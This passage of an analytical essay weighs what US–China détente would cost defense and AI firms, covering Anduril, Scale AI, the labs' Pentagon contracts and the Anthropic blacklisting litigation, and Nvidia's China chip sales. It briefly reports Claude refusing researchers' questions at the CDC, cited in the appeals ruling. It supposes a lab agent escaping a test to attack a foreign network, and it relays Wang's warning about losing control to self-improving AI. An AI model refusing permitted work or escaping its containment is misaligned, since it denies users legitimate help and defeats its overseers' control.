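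The effect on weapons would depend on the wording. A rule that a person must approve each attack would permit Anvil, since an operator authorizes every launch. A rule that a person must be able to call off an attack until the last moment could exclude any weapon designed to finish its mission without a radio link. Large swarms would be a problem under either rule, because one person could hardly supervise two hundred weapons. In one exercise in Taiwan, a single operator deployed two Altius-600M systems against several targets at sea, according to the Taiwanese outlet SUN Media.

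Luckey also objects to such limits on moral grounds. In a TED talk in April 2025, he argued that refusing to put AI in weapons is not morally better, because a land mine cannot tell a school bus from a tank. That is a fair argument against land mines, but a person aims most of the weapons that Anduril's would replace.

The remaining forms of détente would cost Anduril little. Neither an incident channel nor a Trump–Xi pledge on human control that covered only nuclear launches would affect its orders. Shared tests for dangerous general models would not apply to its drones, and freer trade in chips would not bring it Chinese customers. However, trade talks could hurt Anduril even if the resulting deal did not, because Trump has treated arms for Taiwan as something to bargain with.

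### Whether other wars would make up the difference

Anduril might not need a conflict over Taiwan to grow. CNA's *US defense firm Anduril raises $5 billion, doubling its valuation* attributes investors' rush into defense technology in 2026 to the war between the United States and Iran. Poland has ordered missiles, and Israel has begun talks about interceptors. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, puts the Pentagon's budget at $850 billion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026, and says it may reach $1.5 trillion in 2027. With budgets rising that fast, a good supplier could lose one market and still grow.

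The contract data partly support this. The two approvals for Altius sales to Taiwan total $1.4 billion. If Taiwan bought everything over five years, Anduril would receive $280 million a year, or about 13 percent of its 2025 revenue. Losing those sales would hurt, but the company added more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025 alone. Sales to Israel would not easily replace that $280 million. Israel would have to buy 5,600 interceptors a year at the estimated price of about $50,000 each reported by Globes, and that price may already be too high for a deal.

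A broader reconciliation with China would put more at risk. The programs in the table attributable mainly to China have stated values of about $5.4 billion, compared with $250 million for Roadrunner, though the list is incomplete and these values are mostly ceilings. Navies also plan decades ahead, so the United States and Australia would probably still want submarines after a settlement over Taiwan. Shareholders could lose a lot even if sales held up. A return to Anduril's May 2026 valuation would erase $29 billion, more than 13 times its 2025 revenue.

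After a settlement over Taiwan, Anduril could still meet demand from other wars by selling interceptors to Israel and missiles to Poland. It could lose those sales too if Washington and Beijing agreed to stop producing autonomous weapons, which find their own way to a target.

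## Scale AI and Alexandr Wang

Scale AI, a San Francisco company that grew by supplying training data to AI developers, is the lead contractor for Thunderforge, a Pentagon program that uses AI to help commanders plan campaigns. Anduril is a partner in the program. Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, told Trump in January 2025 that America had to win an "AI war". Five months later he left to lead AI work at Meta, and in November 2026 he warned that humanity could lose control of the technology. The leaders of Palantir and Anduril have kept their jobs, so only Wang's statements can be compared before and after a change of employer.

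### Data, evaluation and software

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, and then people show it what a good answer looks like. If a lab wants its model to handle tax questions better, Scale can hire accountants to write difficult questions with correct answers and to rank several of the model's answers. The lab then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Scale also sells evaluation. Experts write questions the model has not seen and grade its answers, so the lab can tell whether a new version is better.

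Scale began in 2016 with simpler work, labeling objects in video for makers of self-driving cars. By April 2025 its customers included Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Wang's testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*Statement by Alexandr Wang*, 2025). He said that Scale had paid its freelance experts nearly $500 million in 2024. That is more than half of its revenue for the year, which Forbes puts at $870 million in *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

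Scale AI's newer business is applications, mainly software that lets AI agents work with a customer's own records. Its customers include law firms, media companies and the military.

### Defense contracts

Scale has long labeled data for the government, and its center in St. Louis produces millions of annotations on maps and satellite images. Its recent defense contracts involve more software. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave Scale a prototype contract for Thunderforge. The system combines language models with simulations and war games played by AI agents, so that officers can test a plan against an enemy's likely responses. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war over Taiwan, and European Command would get it first. Defense One (2025) reported that the Pentagon did not disclose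 the contract's value.

Two other agreements have published values: a $99 million deal with the Army and a five-year agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, which began in September 2025 with a ceiling of $100 million. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) reports that the ceiling rose to $500 million after eight months because orders from across the department had outgrown it. Scale also has a role in Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense system, according to Gokmen's *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (2026).

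Scale is private and does not publish accounts, so the military's share of its revenue has to be estimated. If the Pentagon spent the whole $500 million evenly over five years, Scale would get $100 million a year, or about 10 percent of its 2025 revenue of just under $1 billion. Another estimate uses the applications business, which brought in $200 million to $300 million, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). That would be 20 to 30 percent of revenue, but it includes sales to private companies and leaves out any military labeling that Scale counts in its data business. The share of revenue that depends on rivalry with China is probably well below 30 percent, because much of what the Pentagon buys would be useful even without that rivalry.

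### Wang's case for an AI war

Wang wrote about an AI war well before the advertisement. The record of a July 2023 House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Man and Machine*, includes his essay "The AI War and How to Win It". According to Time, he told the members that AI was "China's Apollo project" and that China was spending three times as much as the United States on developing it. He wanted the Pentagon to centralize its data so that it could train models.

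On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post*. It read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" and directed readers to a five-point plan, according to Semafor's *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025). He told Semafor that the country needed standards to prevent major harms, but added, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

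Scale AI published the plan as a letter to Trump. The table compares its five requests with the company's business.

| Request | Related part of Scale's business |
|---|---|
| Spend more on AI, and divide the money as Wang said leading tech companies do: 60% on computing power, 30% on data, 10% on algorithms | Training data |
| Make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027, including its data | Data preparation and applications for government |
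| Test frontier models, and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for testing | Evaluation |
| Review regulations that could hold back the AI workforce | A marketplace of hundreds of thousands of freelancers |
| Produce the world's cheapest energy | None directly, though its lab customers need electricity |

Four of the five requests would have helped Scale fairly directly. Wang said the government put 90 percent of its AI money into algorithms, which left 10 percent for computing power and data together. Under his formula, data's share would at least triple, but computing power, which Scale doesn't sell, would gain even more.

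The letter gives no source for the formula, and the 30 percent for data looks high. Google, one of Scale's biggest customers, had planned to spend about $200 million with the company in 2025, far less than the tens of billions it spends on data centers each year. Google also had other sources of data, but it would have had to spend a great deal on them to reach that share. The letter also claimed that China's government outspent Washington about ten to one on putting AI to use. In 2023, Wang had given a ratio of three to one, though for a different kind of spending.

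Wang may have been sincere even though his requests matched Scale's products. He told Congress that he had left college to start Scale because almost nobody in AI was thinking seriously about data. Someone who believed that would both found a data company and tell the government to buy more data. But the overlap meant that officials needed a second opinion from someone who didn't sell data.

Wang made the same case at greater length in his April 2025 testimony. He said China led on data, the United States led on computing power, and the two were tied on algorithms. He argued that the country that won on data would "almost certainly win the AI race". He asked for a National AI Data Reserve to pool the government's data and a large AI agent program at every agency within a year, and he suggested tax credits for private investment in data. All of these measures would have created demand for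 what Scale sold.

In his testimony, Wang asked that the United States keep China out of a network of government AI safety institutes formed by ten countries. He also wanted the network to spread NIST's methods for measuring AI around the world. Scale might have gained from the spread of American testing standards, but it was unlikely to lose sales if China joined. Conviction or a wish to please a committee worried about China explains the request to exclude China better than profit does.

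### Meta's investment and Scale's lost customers

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, and Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Meta got no voting power, according to Newsio (2025), but the deal alarmed Scale's other customers. A lab that buys training data has to show its supplier unreleased model outputs and future plans, and a rival now owned almost half of Scale.

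*Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, by the private research firm Sacra, reports that Google pulled back from the $200 million it had planned to spend with Scale. That was nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue and twice what the enlarged Pentagon agreement could bring in each year. Scale laid off workers in July. Jason Droege, who took over from Wang, shifted investment from labeling toward applications, and revenue still grew by almost 15 percent in 2025. Meta remained a customer, so some of that revenue came from Scale's largest shareholder.

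Scale's defense business grew. The Pentagon signed an agreement with Scale three months after Meta invested, and raised the agreement's spending ceiling the following May. As AI labs stopped using Scale and military orders increased, the share of its business tied to US–China rivalry probably rose, even though Wang, its best-known advocate of the AI war, had left.

Its public message nevertheless became less warlike. In May 2026 Droege told Axios (2026) that AI was often too unreliable for critical work in business, the military and government. That is also a sales pitch, since Scale tests AI systems and helps customers make them dependable. The company had not dropped the older theme entirely. *From Prototype to Production* (Harris, 2025), its announcement of the first Pentagon agreement, promised tools to help the military "maintain a decisive advantage". But the change in tone suggests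 that the talk of war came partly from Wang himself, not only from the company's interests.

Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, became Scale's chief executive on August 10, 2026. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) reported on December 1 that Scale had hired a new finance chief and that its last confirmed valuation was still $29 billion. Wang remains chairman, so he has not fully left the defense business.

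### What détente would cost Scale

Like Palantir and Anduril, Scale would lose nothing from an incident channel or a nuclear pledge. It would probably lose little from a broader rule on human control, because Thunderforge helps officers plan and Scale says its agents in that program always work under human oversight. A lasting settlement over Taiwan could reduce demand for planning tools in the Pacific, but European Command would still have a use for them.

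Slower frontier development would threaten Scale's data business, since labs that train fewer models need less training data. Verified limits on computing power might help it, because a lab that could not use more chips would have to improve its models in other ways, such as by using better data. Shared testing could also help Scale by increasing demand for evaluation, despite what Wang told Congress about China.

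Rivalry also helps Scale sell abroad. Wang called countries that had not yet chosen between Western and Chinese technology "AI geopolitical swing states" and asked Washington to promote American products to them. Scale already worked with Qatar and announced a Dubai office in October 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Scale AI establishes Dubai office*). If tensions eased, Gulf governments would still want AI software, but Scale could no longer present buying from it as choosing a side.

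Freer trade could extend to training data as well as chips. In a November 2026 report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China wrote that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models".

### "Superintelligence is Arriving"

Wang posted an essay on X on November 22, 2026. Two days earlier, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Wang argued that AI research is much easier than such a proof, so he expected models to automate the research and improve themselves, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control if nothing constrained this process.

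He also criticized a "lazy" belief in the industry that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'" (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*).

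This call for restraint is vague. The published accounts of the essay mention no pause, limit on computing power or international agreement. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that Wang did not say whether Meta was on the default path.

He was more specific the next day in a follow-up post defending Meta's record, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all labs to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would be a real constraint, but it would also suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve and was trying to catch up with the leading labs when it hired Wang.

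Wang doesn't mention China in the passages these outlets quote, though in January 2025 he had presented competition with China as the reason for almost everything he wanted from the government. Anyone who asks American labs to leave the default path has to consider what Chinese labs would do. But the omission isn't evidence that he now favors an agreement with Beijing.

### What the change of employer can show

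Wang called for an AI war while he was selling data and software to the Pentagon, and he urged caution after he joined a company that earns most of its money from advertising. One would expect this change if his interests shaped his views. But AI also improved greatly between the two statements, and that alone could have made a sincere person more worried.

Wang acknowledged that leaders of other labs had already said much of what was in his essay. If those leaders became more cautious without changing jobs, Wang's move to a new company is not needed to explain why he also became more cautious. They have commercial interests too, however, so the comparison doesn't prove that any of them is sincere.

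It is also unclear how much Wang's view changed. In 2025, while still running Scale, he asked the government to test frontier models and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposed a government race to AGI. His fear of China may date from a 2018 trip there, as he told Congress in 2025, but that account supported the case he was making. The clearest change is in his priorities. He ranked leadership above safety in January 2025 and now puts much more weight on keeping control.

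Wang's support for a measure that would hurt Meta, such as a verified limit on its next training run, would be better evidence of a sincere change. He could also revisit his request to keep China out of the network of safety institutes. Neither Meta nor Scale would lose much if China joined, so his position would reflect his view of China more than his finances.

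## National security contracts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

Some of the labs that bought training data from Scale AI now sell to the Pentagon themselves. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic lost its agreement in March 2026 because it would not drop two restrictions on how the military could use its models. The agreement was worth very little compared with Anthropic's revenue from other customers, but the government's response threatened far more than the contract.

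### How the labs came to sell to the military

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words. It kept a ban on developing weapons with its models and said it wanted to allow national security work such as cyber defense. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril on defenses against drones.

Google had made a more formal promise. After the Maven protests of 2018, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the new principles partly by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win.

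Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with AI safety as its stated purpose, but the company took on classified work early. US intelligence and defense agencies began using its Claude models in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

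The Pentagon's AI office made its award to OpenAI in June 2025 and its awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use commercial chatbots, with Google's Gemini as the first model. xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems, and OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified systems days later. In May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with a larger group of companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI.

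### What $200 million is worth to a lab

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $65 billion. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Even if the Pentagon spent a contract's full $200 million ceiling in one year, that would be about 0.3 percent of either figure.

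Anthropic's figure looks about right. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $67 billion a year. Revenue in all of 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the contract was larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it.

| Comparison | Contract money | Revenue | Share |
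|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: full ceiling against run rate | $200 million | $70 billion | 0.29% |
| Anthropic: full ceiling against run rate | $200 million | $65 billion | 0.31% |
| Anthropic: one year of two against run rate | $100 million | $65 billion | 0.15% |
| Anthropic: one year of two against 2025 revenue | $100 million | $4.6 billion | 2.2% |

Anthropic told investors that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Its revenue was $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, so that share would be less than $350 million. The figure may leave out some government work, because the Pentagon used Claude Gov through partners' platforms and Anthropic may count those partners' payments as commercial revenue. Still, government work probably accounts for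 about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue or less, compared with a rough guess of 10 percent for Palantir's federal work.

The sum is negligible for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025. The contract's ceiling is about 0.05 percent of that. xAI's stake is harder to judge because the company is now part of SpaceX, which launches military satellites. Mint reports that SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with federal agencies are critical to its business. Musk therefore has more to lose from a dispute with the federal government than the size of xAI's contract suggests.

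Even a much larger contract would provide only a small share of revenue at the two biggest independent labs. If the Pentagon paid Anthropic $2 billion a year, ten times the old contract ceiling, that would be about 3 percent of the company's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### What else a contract can bring

A contract gives a lab regular access to the officials who decide what the military needs. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails about contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. But Amodei had dinner with Trump in late September 2026, when the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic's products, so a lab with a strong enough model can apparently reach senior officials without a contract.

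Security clearances last longer than any one contract order, and they protect the companies that hold them, because a newcomer would have to be vetted before it could compete for the same secret work. Cleared employees may also learn what the government knows about Chinese AI. If they then argue for faster AI development, outsiders will have trouble checking claims based on secret information.

The labs also need enormous supplies of electricity and chips, and officials who regard a lab as part of the country's defenses have a reason to help it get them. The USCC's proposed AGI program would have formalized this help by giving government orders priority over commercial ones. The 2025 agreements were ordinary purchases of AI services, and it is unclear whether they helped any lab get a power connection sooner.

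A lab with defense contracts can also argue against regulation by telling Congress that a rule that slows its research will slow the military. But this argument has not kept regulators away. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company switched them off for all its customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. The Federal Trade Commission has since begun investigating the whole industry, including labs that kept their defense contracts.

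These benefits are real but hard to value in dollars, and a lab can get most of them in other ways. They give a lab a reason to stay on good terms with whichever government is in power, but that does not mean the lab needs a rivalry with China.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute grew out of talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. In the fall of 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic that it would have to let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to give up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

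Amodei gave a different reason for each. He wrote to Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency could lawfully buy location records on millions of people and use a model to assemble them into a file on each person, and a contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this.

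Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the two sides were fighting over who should decide how the military uses AI, rather than over any particular operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, puts the government's case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a vendor which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product. Such uncertainty is a problem in battle, when a commander can't stop to negotiate with the vendor.

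Anthropic could not switch Claude Gov off or see how the Pentagon was using it, so that worry applies less to Claude Gov than to software that a vendor can disable. Anthropic's two restrictions were only written terms, which it would have had to enforce by going to court or ending the contract. They therefore posed less danger to operations than the Pentagon suggested, but also gave the public less protection than Anthropic's supporters might assume.

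### From ultimatum to exclusion

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

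Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that no defense contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic replied that no amount of intimidation would change its position and promised to sue.

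OpenAI announced its agreement that same night. Chief executive Sam Altman said that the Pentagon would use OpenAI's models on classified networks and that the contract reflected two principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These resembled Anthropic's two restrictions, but OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes and tied its limits largely to existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that applied even to lawful uses. Within days, after widespread criticism, OpenAI added clearer wording on the surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic.

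The formal steps against Anthropic came the following week, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which cites a court opinion. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The military could therefore keep using software for up to six months after calling it too risky for its contractors, and it went on using Claude in the war with Iran. Judge Lin found that officials also kept pursuing a contract right after the blacklisting and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

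Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers. The Pentagon had reason to make the switch sound easy, but if the figure is even roughly accurate, Anthropic's withdrawal delayed the military by months at most.

### Two laws and two rulings

The government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. One challenged the use of Section 3252, a military procurement statute, and the other the use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The cases rested on largely the same facts but had opposite outcomes.

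| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, March 26 | Against Anthropic, April 8 |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Exclusion in force, with a rehearing request pending |

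Lin harshly criticized the government's evidence. Its entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude inside military systems, then conceded that the company had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them.

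According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority of the appeals judges instead held that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the exclusion. They also held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company made no further changes to the model. The Pentagon had skipped procedures that the law requires before an exclusion, but the majority called the error harmless.

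Part of the evidence for that ruling is weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at an agency. Lin's order describes such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. The majority also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms, but Amodei maintained that the company had never objected to a particular operation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under FASCSA as well.

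Both accounts of the motive can be partly true. The ultimatum was about a contract term, which fits the majority's reading. But a wish to keep unreliable software out of military systems would not explain a ban on contractors buying Claude for their own accounting departments. Trump's post calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" also fits Lin's conclusion better.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, contractors must remove Claude from Pentagon work when a contracting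 officer tells them to in writing, but may use it for everything else.

The Pentagon has not softened its position. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those categories are much broader than the two uses in Lin's account of the negotiations.

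### The price of refusing

Anthropic's refusal meant giving up at most $100 million a year at a time when its revenue was growing by billions. But on February 26, Amodei could not have known that Anthropic would lose only the contract. Amazon and Google, which supply much of the company's computing power, are both defense contractors. If they had followed Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic could have lost the means to run its models. Its lawyers told the appeals court that canceled contracts might cost the company hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

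Anthropic believed that Hegseth had no legal power to impose so wide a ban, so it had some reason to think the worst would not happen. It may also have expected to gain favor with customers and researchers who dislike military AI. Still, a company that cared only about money would probably have signed, as its competitors did. If sincerity is judged by whether a company's stated beliefs conflict with its profits, Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of it than anything Palantir or Anduril has had occasion to provide.

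Anthropic's legal form may have made refusal easier. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The founders gained 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters only with the share offering in November, so that control cannot explain this refusal, though it could protect a future one.

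Anthropic's business did not visibly suffer from its dispute with the Pentagon. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and its revenue in the third quarter alone was higher. Its share offering in November raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business. No court has tested that estimate, and the company might have grown even faster without the dispute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could make customers delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, however the litigation ends.

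When Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, nobody declared the company a danger to the country. In 2026, the government responded to a supplier's narrower refusal by threatening to take over its product or destroy its relations with its partners. Courts took a month to block the broadest of these measures, and a weaker company might have given in before then.

The appeals court's ruling leaves the government in a strong position. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now reach any American company whose terms of use conflict with what an agency wants. TechNet and three other trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Their employers kept selling to the Pentagon.

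Officials could not drop Anthropic entirely. While defending the blacklisting in court, they continued to discuss working with the company on Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. A frontier lab has some bargaining power because the government wants its models, but the Pentagon's quick move to other suppliers shows that it has little when several labs offer something similar.

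Here the state was using its purchasing power to discipline a company, whereas Eisenhower worried about companies' influence over the state. This matters for détente because a lab that fears similar treatment may repeat the government's line on China, whatever its own view. That fear would discourage a lab from publicly calling for limits if Washington wants a race, or from fighting a deal with Beijing if Washington wants one.

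### Defense contracts and commercial growth

Anthropic's restrictions covered Americans' privacy and autonomous killing, not China, and it was willing to help the military hack foreign networks. Its refusal shows that it would give up defense revenue on principle, but not that it would welcome an easing of the US–China rivalry. It also supports export controls on chips.

The contracts themselves give the labs little reason to resist most forms of détente. An incident channel would cost them nothing, and it could help them if one of their agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network. Shared testing would take some staff time. A binding US–China rule on human control of weapons might benefit Anthropic, since its competitors could no longer win orders by accepting uses that it refuses. If improved relations led the Pentagon to stop buying from the labs, Anthropic and OpenAI would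 each lose well under 1 percent of their revenue at the contract values published in 2025.

Slower frontier development could cost Anthropic far more than its Pentagon contract is worth. The company's revenue grew by 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. If it would have grown at the same rate again, but an agreed slowdown held it flat for one quarter, Anthropic would forgo about $7.6 billion in those three months, 38 times the contract's ceiling. The real loss would probably be smaller, because businesses that have barely begun to use today's models would keep buying them. But growth does depend on new releases. thezvi attributes the third quarter's relatively slow growth partly to customers liking Anthropic's models less than OpenAI's.

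Anthropic has also committed to spending about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of that. This averages at least $45 billion a year, more than its total revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. The commitment gives Anthropic a strong interest in increasing its AI sales, which it would have even if the Pentagon had never bought anything and China had no AI industry.

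Despite this commercial interest, several labs have backed limiting the pace of AI development as long as others do the same, because a company loses most from a slowdown when its rivals carry on. A verified agreement that bound Chinese developers could therefore be easier for an American lab to accept than a purely domestic rule. It would still restrict the sale of better models to businesses and consumers, which account for nearly all of the labs' revenue.

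## Nvidia's interest in selling chips to China

Nvidia designs the chips that run much of the world's AI. It would gain from freer trade in chips, which Anthropic opposes, and lose from slower frontier development, which Anthropic and several other labs say they could accept. Chinese customers once provided about a fifth of its revenue. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast $108 billion in revenue for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data center computing products in China.

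### What the controls cost

The US government first restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in August 2022. Nvidia responded to each new rule by designing a weaker chip that stayed just under the limit, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump administration's next wave of China AI chip export rules*. The table draws on *Segment Information* in Nvidia's annual report and on a later quarterly filing. It starts after the first controls, so it mostly shows the effect of later ones.

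| Fiscal year (ends in late January) | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| 2027, first half | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in fiscal 2025, when the company could still sell its H20 chip there without a license. The U.S. government began requiring a license on April 9, 2025. For the quarter that included that date, Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion and a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. Its revenue from Chinese customers fell from $9.7 billion that quarter to $4.0 billion the next.

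These figures count customers by the location of their headquarters, so they overstate what Nvidia ships to China. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Chinese customers spent $7.9 billion, but Nvidia shipped less than $0.9 billion of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, to China. Gaming and workstation products could account for the rest only if China had bought nearly all of those products that Nvidia sold worldwide. More likely, Chinese companies also bought data center equipment, some of it for use in other countries.

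In May 2025, Huang estimated that China was a $50 billion market for AI chips. Winning half of that would add $25 billion a year to Nvidia's revenue, or about 5 percent of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027. Nvidia has grown since Huang's estimate, and the Chinese market probably has too. The company also says it is short of some supplies, so selling a chip in China might mean selling one fewer elsewhere.

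### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia got permission to sell H20s again in August 2025. Huang agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. But the Chinese government restricted purchases, and Nvidia could not sell its stock of the chips.

In November 2025, the White House decided to block sales to China of the B30A, a newer scaled-down Nvidia chip, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), which cites The Information. Beijing told new data centers with state funding to use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

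In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 and can train modern AI models. Officials hoped that controlled sales would slow China's progress toward making its own chips while the United States withheld newer generations from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

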